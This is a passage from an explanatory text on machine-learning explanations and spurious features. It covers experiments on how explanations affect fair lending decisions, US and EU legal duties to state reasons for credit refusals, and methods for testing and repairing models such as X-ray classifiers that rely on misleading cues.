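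Goyal, Baumler and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), with 350 people and about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper. They assigned each borrower an invented gender, so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time, and an invented university, which was sometimes a women's college. One model used gender and another used the university. The explanations showed each feature's contribution as a bar, so they were accurate reports of simple linear models.

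Participants judged ten applicants, with or without explanations. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay, which gives a parity of

40% / 60% ≈ 0.67

Parity is the acceptance rate for women divided by the rate for men. American anti-discrimination law treats a figure below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. After the first ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model had failed this standard. They also told some participants who saw universities how strongly each university was associated with women or men. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table lists the significant effects.

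| Change | Model that used gender | Model that used the university |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | People noticed the unfairness more, but parity fell | People did not notice the unfairness more, and parity fell |
| Disclosing the bias, without explanations | None | None |
| Disclosing the bias and the link to gender, without explanations | Not tested | People noticed the unfairness more |
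| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | More women accepted, with no significant change in parity | People rated the model less fair, and parity rose |
| Disclosing the bias and the link to gender, with explanations | Not tested | People noticed the unfairness more, and parity rose |

When the university was the proxy, people needed to know its link to gender before they could recognise the problem in a faithful explanation. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but was unsure how to find discrimination in the charts. Others saw a negative bar next to a women's college and faulted the applicant, writing that she "didn't go to a good college". People who saw no explanations relied on their own ideas of which colleges were good.

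The explanations made people's decisions less equal but more accurate. Accuracy rose because Goyal and colleagues had built the difference between men and women into the records, so people who followed the model's bias would be right more often. A lender who checked only whether the explanations made decisions more accurate would have counted them as a success.

Disclosure mostly offset harm that the explanations had caused. Goyal and colleagues found that people who had both explanations and disclosures recognised the bias better than people who had neither, but did not make significantly fairer decisions. In every condition, though, people's decisions were fairer than the model's predictions alone.

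### When readers follow the model anyway

The results for gender are the most worrying, because the explanations named the feature and participants understood it. Many wrote that they were trying to ignore gender, yet as a group they accepted fewer women than people who had seen no explanation did. One participant, who knew that the model was biased, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others added up the positive and negative bars, including the bar for gender, which they had reason to distrust.

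The measurement may slightly overstate how much people deferred to the model, because Goyal and colleagues counted "neutral" answers as agreement. After learning about the link to gender, many people acknowledged the bias against women's colleges but still answered "neutral" or agreed that a woman would repay late. A lender who knows that gender should not count against an applicant still needs other evidence to judge whether she will repay.

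People can also overreact to a suspicious feature. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to predict occupations from short biographies with an AI's recommendation. Explanations changed how fair people thought the AI was, and this perception was related to how often they followed its recommendations. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender instead of words relevant to the job. These overrides were no more accurate than the others.

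Schoeffer and colleagues found that people made the opposite mistake when the highlighted words looked relevant, relying on the AI in a way that reinforced errors in line with gender stereotypes. As Selbst and Barocas would expect, people were judging the explanation by intuition, and a feature can look relevant even when the output is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind do not reliably make decisions fairer.

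How the system words its advice may matter as much as the explanation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. Both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men when a biased system recommended what to do, but not when it only flagged a description of the situation. For the X-ray model, this suggests that a doctor might find it easier to disagree with "image resembles those of ill patients" than with "treat for pneumonia", though nobody has shown that the result carries over to diagnosis.

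In a more recent experiment, people were told about an AI's bias as they made decisions. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole. Each person decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias when they saw the chart than when they decided alone.

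This result is more hopeful than Goyal and colleagues' result, but the two experiments tested different things. Daish and colleagues balanced the recommendations so that the AI would not introduce a bias, and randomly generated the bias figures in the charts. The charts improved fairness only marginally over the same kind of recommendations without charts. The experiment is therefore evidence that a warning can make people more careful about their own prejudices, but it did not test whether they can correct a biased model.

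### How to test an explanation on its readers

A hospital can run a small version of these experiments before it gives explanations to its doctors. It needs cases in which the model is right as well as cases in which a spurious feature has made it wrong. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 patients, each of whom is either ill or not, and a doctor who rejects its output always chooses the other diagnosis:

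| | Doctors follow correct outputs | Doctors follow wrong outputs | Patients diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 80% | 83 |
| Explanation A | 90% | 30% | 88 |
| Explanation B | 40% | 30% | 43 |

Both explanations lead doctors to reject 70% of the wrong outputs. If the hospital looked only at those cases, it would think the explanations were equally good. But explanation B makes doctors suspicious of the correct outputs too, so they would do much better without it.

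Asking doctors whether they like an explanation will not reveal what they will conclude from it. The same review of medical imaging describes an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those ratings would be a bad sign if the model relied on a hospital tag and the explanations made people trust it more.

The hospital should also not warn the doctors about the tag unless it plans to give the same warning to everyone who uses the model. Some of the test X-rays should have no tag, because many of the X-rays doctors see will not have one. If the doctors notice the tag only after a warning, the hospital has to supply the warning along with the explanation.

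## Check what a legally required statement of reasons shows

In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant credit must give its reasons. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, national origin and several other characteristics, and from Regulation B, which implements the Act. A lender can fulfil the duty by accurately reporting that it refused the applicant because of a spurious feature.

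### What the lender has to disclose

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*. Under this commentary, a lender must disclose its principal reasons, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender cannot leave out any principal reason, although the commentary advises that disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

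Under the commentary, a lender must also disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. This comes close to a legal demand for faithfulness without justification. The rule concerns what is clear to the applicant, so it does not permit lenders to use factors unconnected with repayment. But the lender does not have to show the connection in the notice.

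The same standard applies to people. If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must come from the parts of the application that she reviewed. A lender also cannot merely say that it used a credit report. If it refused the loan because of overdue debts in the report, it has to say so.

Congress added the notice duty in 1976. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes two purposes behind it. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants should learn where they fell short so they can improve their applications or correct errors. Neither purpose is served if the stated reasons are unfaithful, as when a lender refuses someone because of her race but writes "length of residence".

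### How a bank could choose the reasons

A model may use far more features than a notice can list, and Regulation B does not prescribe one method for choosing among them. Under its commentary, a lender can, for example, pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for more complex models, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. As Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct it, the procedure has four steps:

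1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand. Several measures of card debt might become "credit use".
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors from the reference applicant's values to the rejected applicant's, and calculate each factor's Shapley value for the change in predicted risk.
4. Report the factors that raised the risk most.

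The procedure measures risk in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default. A higher number means a riskier application.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 20%. Its reference applicant has log-odds of default of −1.5, which is a probability of 18%, so she just passes. The table compares her with an applicant the lender refused.

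| Factor | Reference applicant | Refused applicant | Effect of switching this factor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 6 years | 8 months | +0.9 |
| Credit use | 30% of card limits | 70% of card limits | +0.3 |
| Income | $45,000 | $70,000 | −0.6 |

Short residence and high credit use also add 0.2 when they occur together. The refused applicant's log-odds are therefore −1.5 + 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.7, which is a 33% probability of default.

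Residence adds 0.9 if the procedure switches it before credit use and 1.1 if it switches it afterwards. Each happens in half of the possible orders, so the Shapley value of residence is the average, +1.0. The same calculation gives credit use +0.4. Income gets −0.6, which is negative because it helped her. A notice with two reasons would list "length of residence" and "credit use".

This notice is faithful. If the applicant had lived at her address for six years, with nothing else different, the model would have predicted a 14% risk and approved her. Reducing her credit use to 30% would have left her predicted risk at 23%, still too high for approval.

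Now suppose the lender trained the model on loans from a period when it worked with a dishonest broker. The broker looked for people who had just moved, then exaggerated their incomes and arranged loans they could not afford. Recent movers who applied directly to the lender defaulted no more often than other borrowers with the same income and credit use. The lender has since dropped the broker, so short residence no longer indicates a higher risk. If people born abroad are more likely to have moved recently, length of residence is also a proxy for national origin.

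None of this changes the notice. The applicant can check whether the lender recorded her eight months correctly, but she cannot find out about the broker. If she waits five years and applies again, the model will approve her, even though waiting will not have made her more likely to repay. She may also miss the link to national origin, since people in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment often missed such links until someone pointed them out.

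### Choices that decide which reasons appear

Tests of faithfulness can disagree, and the procedure's designers face similar choices, including which reference applicant to compare a refused applicant with. Nair and colleagues allow several, but illustrate the procedure with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues prefer someone close to the boundary between approval and refusal, because the notice should explain why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving her. The first method in the official commentary also compares her with people who only just passed.

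The choice of reference applicant can determine whether a notice lists a spurious feature. Suppose the lender switched to a reference applicant who was otherwise the same but had almost no card debt, and this lowered the reference log-odds by 0.8. The Shapley value of credit use would rise from 0.4 to 1.2, and that of residence would stay at 1.0. A notice with only one reason would then list credit use instead of residence, although both sets of values describe the same model accurately.

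Interactions between factors are harder to handle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
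| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had recorded her credit use incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it. If credit use were a spurious feature, she would not learn that it had counted against her.

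Ranking factors by the last column would not always work either. If either of two bad factors is enough on its own for a penalty, both would get a zero, as the left tag did in the earlier example of an X-ray with two hospital tags. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify how it treats interactions based on the purpose of the notice.

Grouping features can also hide a spurious one. If the lender included residence in a factor called "credit history", the applicant would probably think of her past debts. The lender would then struggle to show that it had accurately described what the model scored.

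### The test that asked for a justification

Two recent changes in federal policy have left the notice duty in place. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give accurate reasons even for decisions made with complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025. The agency had decided to generally stop issuing guidance, and its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) covered 67 documents without disputing what they said. The withdrawal did not change the regulation or the official commentary, so a lender with a complex model has the same duty as before.

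The second change matters more for justification. In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the rule, reproduces the old wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The NCLC also confirms that the rule did not change the notice duty, and says the rule took effect on July 21, 2026.

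Under the effects test, a lending practice could be illegal even if it looked neutral and nobody intended to discriminate. There were three things to establish:

1. Does the practice have a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group?
2. If so, does it meet a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, could the lender reasonably meet that need as well in a way that causes less disparity?

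Suppose the lender in the example approves 50% of applicants born abroad and 75% of the others, and the residence factor causes most of the gap. The lender would have had to defend the factor. It could have shown that recent movers used to default more often, but an opponent could have pointed to the lender's newer loans, on which recent movers did not default more often. If dropping the factor would let the lender approve more people born abroad without more defaults, the lender would have had little defense left.

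The notice only identified a factor, "length of residence", so it could not have settled any of this. It does not show how many people in each group the lender approved, or how often recent movers default. The effects test required the lender to give a reason for using the factor.

The effects test was still much narrower than a general demand for justification, because it applied only when a practice disadvantaged a protected group. If a model penalised people who applied on a Tuesday, and every group was equally likely to apply then, the test would not have helped them. A lender might also have been able to defend a factor that nobody could explain, provided it predicted default and no fairer alternative predicted it as well.

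Under the new commentary, the Act prohibits neutral criteria only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of" advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. That intention is difficult to prove when a computer has set the weights, because the lender's engineers may never have thought about national origin. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies, so engineers may find it harder to claim ignorance in future. But keeping a feature after a warning is still different from using it in order to disadvantage someone.

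The dispute over the rule is mainly about how to read the Act. The CFPB argues that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics but lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has looked for in other discrimination laws. It also worries that the effects test encouraged lenders to consider race and sex when designing their policies, to avoid liability. NCLC replies that the Supreme Court read similar language in employment law as covering effects, and that a 1976 Senate report named that decision as a guide to the Act. Regulation B had included the test for almost 50 years.

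The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the rule, and two other organisations filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Courts have the final word on what the Act means, so an applicant can still ask one to reject the agency's reading, but she can no longer rely on the regulation.

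### Other American rules that examine the basis

If the applicant wants a mortgage, she has a better option under the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans to buy or improve a home and loans secured by one. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act prohibits practices with an unjustified disparate impact. Some states also apply a disparate-impact test to other kinds of credit. NCLC notes that New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a decision with a disparate impact may violate state law.

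Regulation B does require lenders to check whether some models work. A lender may use age as a predictive factor only in a statistically sound scoring system, and it may not count old age against an applicant. The CFPB requires lenders that use age this way to recheck their systems periodically, for example by comparing how often borrowers with different scores fall behind on payments. If a system no longer predicts risk soundly, the lender must adjust it.

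This check applies to the whole system, so it might not catch the residence factor. Income and credit use could predict default so well that the overall score still ranked borrowers correctly. The loan records would also contain few of the recent movers the model had refused, so the lender would have little evidence that the model was wrong about them.

A right to correct data has a different limit, which is that it helps only people whose data is wrong. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and to let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). An applicant whose record says she has lived at her address for eight months could correct it if she had really lived there for eight years, but she would have nothing to correct if the record were accurate.

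### The European right to an explanation

European Union law requires more explanation than Regulation B does. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate.

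The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not be. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

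"Length of residence" alone would probably not meet this standard. The lender might have to write something like "our model treats less than two years at an address as a sign of higher risk, and would have approved you if you had lived there for six years". This is more useful than the American notice and equally faithful, but it still contains no evidence that recent movers are less likely to repay. The court connected the right to information with the right to contest an automated decision, so the applicant could use the explanation to start a challenge. She would need to get the evidence about the broker elsewhere.

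Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessments of people's creditworthiness. A person has this right when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she believes have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even when an employee makes the final decision, but not where EU law already provides the same right.

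Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. Anyone relying on Article 86 should therefore check the amended timetable as well as the article.

Article 10 of the AI Act deals more directly with the basis of the decision. It requires developers of high-risk systems to use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and to examine the data for possible biases. A developer who did this properly might discover that most of the recent movers in the records had come from one broker. The Commission proposed to postpone this duty as well.

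The table applies these rules to the refused applicant, assuming that the lender reports the residence factor accurately.

| Rule | What the lender or developer must provide | Is a faithful report enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B notice | The principal reasons actually used | Yes |
| EU data protection law | An intelligible account of how it used her data | Yes, if it explains how residence affected the result |
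| Article 86 of the AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably, if it also explains the system's role |
| Colorado's AI law | The data used and a way to correct errors | No, she must also see the data and be able to correct them |
| Ban on intentional discrimination | A decision not based on a protected trait or an intentional proxy for one | No, though the report may help her find evidence |
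| Fair Housing Act, for home loans | A legitimate need for a practice that disadvantages a protected group | No |
| Regulation B's rule for scoring systems that use age | Evidence that the system still predicts risk | No |
| Article 10 of the AI Act | Suitable training data, examined for bias | No |

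## Add the missing evidence, or repair the model

If a faithful explanation shows that the X-ray model relies on the hospital tag, an engineer can reject the model, limit its use, look for evidence that the tag is a sound basis for prediction, or change the model.

Rejecting the model is safest when one fault suggests others. Caruana and colleagues list three ways the pneumonia project could have repaired its neural networks: retrain them without asthmatic patients, remove the asthma feature, or relabel every asthmatic in the data as having died. Each would have dealt only with the fault the researchers knew about. But rejecting the model also does harm if doctors make more mistakes without it.

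Limiting the model's use makes sense if the feature is reliable in some places, as the ward tag is. Accepting the output only when the lungs support it is less useful. In the hospital group's 100 X-rays, the tag and the lungs point to the same answer in 88. The model is right about all 88, but anyone who looked only at the lungs would be too.

Looking for more evidence is best when nobody knows what the feature stands for, as with the thin collarbone. If thin collarbones still predict pneumonia among patients of the same age whose X-rays came from the same machine, they may be a real sign of risk and worth keeping in the model.

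Changing the model is worth trying when the rest of it is useful. Here, lung whiteness alone gives the right diagnosis for 98 of the 100 X-rays, compared with 90 for the tag model.

### What should accompany the explanation

A developer who wants a hospital to accept the model's output should provide four kinds of evidence with the explanation. The table shows what an honest developer would write in the archive world, where the tag marks the source of the image.

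| Evidence | Example for the tag model |
|---|---|
| Where the data came from | Most images of ill patients came from an archive that tags every image, and most others from one that tags none. |
| Why the developer chose the label | The label is whether a radiologist's report mentions pneumonia, because every image had a report. |
| Results by group and site | The model is right about 90% of patients in the original data and 50% at a new hospital. It is right about one in six tagged patients with clear lungs. |
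| Why the feature is an acceptable basis | The developer would have to argue that an archive's stamp indicates illness in the hospital's own patients. |

Nobody could defend the last claim after reading the first row. In the ward world, the developer could argue that the tag marks the ward for the sickest patients and that the hospital has a similar ward. The hospital could check both, and would know to check again if it reorganised its wards.

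A reader also needs facts about the data to tell evidence from a suppressor variable. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a hiring model may put weight on sex either to predict job performance or to remove the influence of sex from other features.

They want developers to decide what an explanation is for before designing a method, and propose six steps:

1. Find out what information the users and other people involved need.
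2. Turn those needs into formal requirements.
3. Design a method to meet the requirements.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets them.
5. Test the method on data for which the right explanation is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether the X-ray model relies on features that only indicate an image's source. Developers could require the method to flag any feature the model uses that correlates with illness in the pooled images but not among images from the same source. The method would flag the archive tag, because each archive tags all its images or none. It would not flag the ward tag, which correlates with illness within a single hospital. The method would need a record of each image's source, which the model does not contain.

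Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a requirement captures what people wanted, so they recommend that people from several professions agree on it. Tests with known answers can expose a bad method but cannot cover every real situation.

### Editing an additive model

Additive models such as the GA2M are the easiest to repair. An editor looks at a feature's curve, decides which part is wrong, and redraws or deletes it.

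Even this requires some care. Deleting 2T from the tag model's formula would leave L − 1.5, which is below 0 for every patient, so the model would never output "ill". Caruana and colleagues avoid this problem by shifting each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. In this form, the tag model is

score = 2(T − 0.5) + (L − 0.5)

Deleting the first term leaves L − 0.5. The tagged patient with clear lungs now gets a score of −0.3, so the output is "not ill". Accuracy on the 100 X-rays rises from 90% to 98%.

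In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe GAM Changer, a tool for editing such models by hand. They worked with a physician to edit the pneumonia model, which predicted about the same risk for patients over 100 as for people 30 years younger. The team had no good evidence that these patients were safer, so it raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients.

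The edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000 patients, because the model now misclassified two survivors it had previously classified correctly. The edit affected only 28 patients in the sample, so overall accuracy could have changed only slightly even if the edit had been bad. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who tend to live longer.

The team deleted asthma's effect from the model, which gave asthmatics an average risk. In the earlier example with invented death rates, this would raise an asthmatic's predicted risk from 5% to about 10%, although 20% of asthmatics would die if sent home. A doctor who sends home patients with a predicted risk below 8% would now admit asthmatics, but one with a 12% cutoff would still send them home. An editor could set a higher risk by hand, but the records do not contain the right number. Wang and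 colleagues call their edit a step in the right direction and say further experiments are needed.

Experts can also disagree about whether a pattern needs editing. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model in which applicants with almost no debt seemed less likely to repay than those with a little more. Five thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five flattened the curve anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. GAM Changer lets users undo edits and saves each one with a time and a note, so an auditor can see who changed the curve and why, and dispute the reason.

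### Penalising reliance during training

A neural network has no separate curve for a tag that an engineer could delete. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead changed what training rewards. A person marks the features that should not matter in each training example, and training minimises

loss = error on the labels + λ × sum of (slope for each marked feature)² + a small penalty on large weights

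The slope is how quickly the output changes as the feature changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the tag model, the score's slope for the tag is 2, so each marked image would add 4λ to the penalty. Training would reduce the tag's weight until any further reduction would increase the loss from errors by more than it lowered the penalty.

Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They put a grey square in a corner of each image. Its shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When training penalized the network for relying on the squares, test accuracy matched the 96% that the same kind of network achieved on digits without squares.

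More recent results are less impressive. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to identify the clothing. They added one of three misleading cues: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background matched to the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. Methods that penalised or corrected the heatmap increased the share of it on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the researchers randomised the cues, these methods improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

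Training on extra images that showed only the clothing improved average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It helped most with patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, and less with tints, because clothing cut out of a tinted image is still tinted.

Better penalties may still help. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) accounts for noise in the attributions and reports better results than earlier methods with only 20% of the training examples marked. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that penalising the wrong reasons does not necessarily produce the right ones, and that people who know about a spurious cue would do better to remove it and train on clean data. This is good advice for a tag in the corner of an X-ray, which an engineer can crop out, but cropping cannot remove a difference in sharpness.

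### Retraining the last layer or removing an internal feature

An engineer may not need to retrain the whole network. The last layer usually weights features computed by earlier layers. If those features include lung opacity as well as the tag, the engineer can keep the earlier layers and train a new last layer on equal numbers of images from ill patients with tags, ill patients without tags, healthy patients with tags, and healthy patients without tags. The tag is right only half the time in these images, so giving it weight would not make the new layer more accurate.

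In experiments on photographs and text, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, 2025) found that last-layer retraining significantly improved accuracy in the worst-performing group only when the new data were better balanced than the original training data. An engineer therefore usually has to know which images have a tag before she can use this method.

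She can also try to remove the tag from the internal features. One method, P-ClArC, has three steps:

1. Collect images with and without the cue.
2. Find a direction in the network's activations that separates the two groups.
3. Remove the differences between images along that direction, so that later layers cannot use them.

A related method, RR-ClArC, leaves the direction in place but trains the network further with a penalty for sensitivity to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) instead creates new training data. A generator edits images until the network changes its output, and an expert judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

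Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared these methods on microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, one of which produced pinker images. They made two training sets of 800 images each. In the first set, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. In the second, the healthy tissue came equally from both hospitals. They also used images of ovarian follicles, where size was a misleading sign of maturity. The table gives accuracy on new images, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue.

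| Repair | Tissue, hospital predicts both classes | Tissue, healthy images split evenly | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced data | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Remove the cue's direction (P-ClArC) | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| Penalise sensitivity to the direction (RR-ClArC) | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Add edited images (CFKD) | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

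RR-ClArC produced the largest improvement in the table, 26 percentage points, but made the network slightly worse on the other set of tissue images. With the best repair for each set, the network still misclassified almost one in five images. Last-layer retraining might have done better with more data, since it used only 32 tissue images, all from the original training data. The test may have been easier for CFKD than practical use would be, because a model trained on unbiased data took the place of the expert.

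All the methods in the table except CFKD also required information about which images had the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these images by grouping similar heatmaps, but for four of their nine datasets, including one of the tissue sets, they report no repairs based on those groups.

### What a repair can make worse

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even if the other features contain all the information needed. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves this for linear models with too few training examples to determine every weight.

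To illustrate their argument with a made-up X-ray example, suppose the severity of a disease is twice the opacity of the left lung plus twice that of the right. Every training patient has an opacity of 1 in the left lung and 0 in the right. The hospital also assigns each patient a care level, equal to left opacity plus 1.5 times right opacity. Among the weights that fit the data, training finds those with the smallest sum of squares.

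The original model gives the left lung and the care level a weight of 1 each. The repaired model, which leaves out the care level, gives the left lung a weight of 2 and the right lung no weight. For a new patient with an opacity of 1 in both lungs, a severity of 4, and a care level of 2.5, the original model predicts a severity of 3.5, while the repaired model predicts only 2. The care level contained information about the right lung that the training patients could not provide. If the hospital had given less care to patients with opaque right lungs, removing the care level could have helped.

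Khani and Liang also trained a network to judge from photographs whether celebrities were wearing lipstick. They compared a version that also used a label for earrings with one that did not.

| Person in the photograph | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
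| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, but it rose by 26 points for people with only earrings and fell by 11 for people with both. The effects were even more uneven in a system for detecting abusive comments. After Khani and Liang hid words for social groups, the system became 19 points more accurate on harmless comments containing "gay" but 40 points less accurate on abusive ones. A site that wants to protect gay users would have to decide whether flagging fewer harmless comments is worth missing more abuse.

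More training data can reduce the loss of accuracy. Khani and Liang also had the original network label 50,000 unlabelled photographs, then used them to train a new network that did not receive the earrings label. The new network's overall accuracy was 83.2%, and it correctly classified 58.7% of the people with only earrings, so it kept most of the benefit of the repair with little loss of accuracy.

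Removing one spurious feature can also make the model rely more on another. Suppose white lungs, a tag and a laterality marker always occur together in the training images of ill patients, and their weights must add up to a score of 2. The smallest weights that do this are 2/3 each. If an engineer deletes the tag and retrains the model, the lungs and the marker get a weight of 1 each, so the model relies more on the marker. Khani and Liang saw a small effect of this kind when they removed hair color from a lipstick model, which became more sensitive to the earrings label.

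The same could happen with the pneumonia model. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining the model would change the curves for correlated features. The records also include wheezing, for example, and its curve could come to include part of the asthma pattern. Editing the asthma curve without retraining avoids this, but any part of the pattern already in the wheezing curve would remain.

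### How to test a repair

After a repair, the engineer will probably ask for a new explanation. If the tag's attribution is now 0, the model may be using the lungs, or it may have switched to a laterality marker that always accompanied the tag. The table compares both possibilities with the original model on the 100 X-rays, assuming the marker matches the tag in all of them.

| Test | Tag model | Model that uses the lungs | Model that uses the marker |
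|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to the tag, for the tagged patient | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on the original images | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Accuracy with tags assigned at random | 50% | 98% | 90% |
| Accuracy with tags and markers assigned at random | 50% | 98% | 50% |

The third model is still faulty, but neither the new attribution for the tag nor a test that changes only the tag shows this. A complete attribution would give the marker +1.0, and an engineer who knew about markers would notice. But if the model had switched to relying on image sharpness, a heatmap could highlight the lungs and make the repair look successful.

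The danger is greater when training has directly rewarded better-looking explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues combined four training methods on images in which the coloured patch matched the clothing 95% of the time. The network became more accurate when the patches were random, and its heatmaps moved towards the clothing but became less faithful. The researchers think the training shifted the explanations towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour, so the new heatmaps understated how much the network still relied on other features.

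The best test is accuracy on new cases in which the suspected feature, and anything that accompanied it, are no longer correlated with the label. Images from a hospital whose data was not used for training or repair are a good choice, provided the old correlations do not hold there. The engineer should report the results separately for ill and healthy patients with and without the tag, since an average can hide a drop in accuracy that the repair caused in one group.

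Dembinsky and colleagues also tested their networks on images that showed only the clothing or only the cue. These tests can show what a network recognises, but not which feature determines its output when the two conflict. Even the original tag model would diagnose 98 of the 100 patients correctly from their lungs if an engineer set the tag to its average, although the tag always determines the diagnosis when both features are present.

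Ross and colleagues warn that validation data are a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be if they contain the same misleading cue as the training data. An engineer who chose the most accurate model on such data might choose the unrepaired one. Validation data also need enough exceptions to the old pattern. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the smallest groups had two validation images each, so accuracy in those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

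### Whether to use an interpretable model from the start

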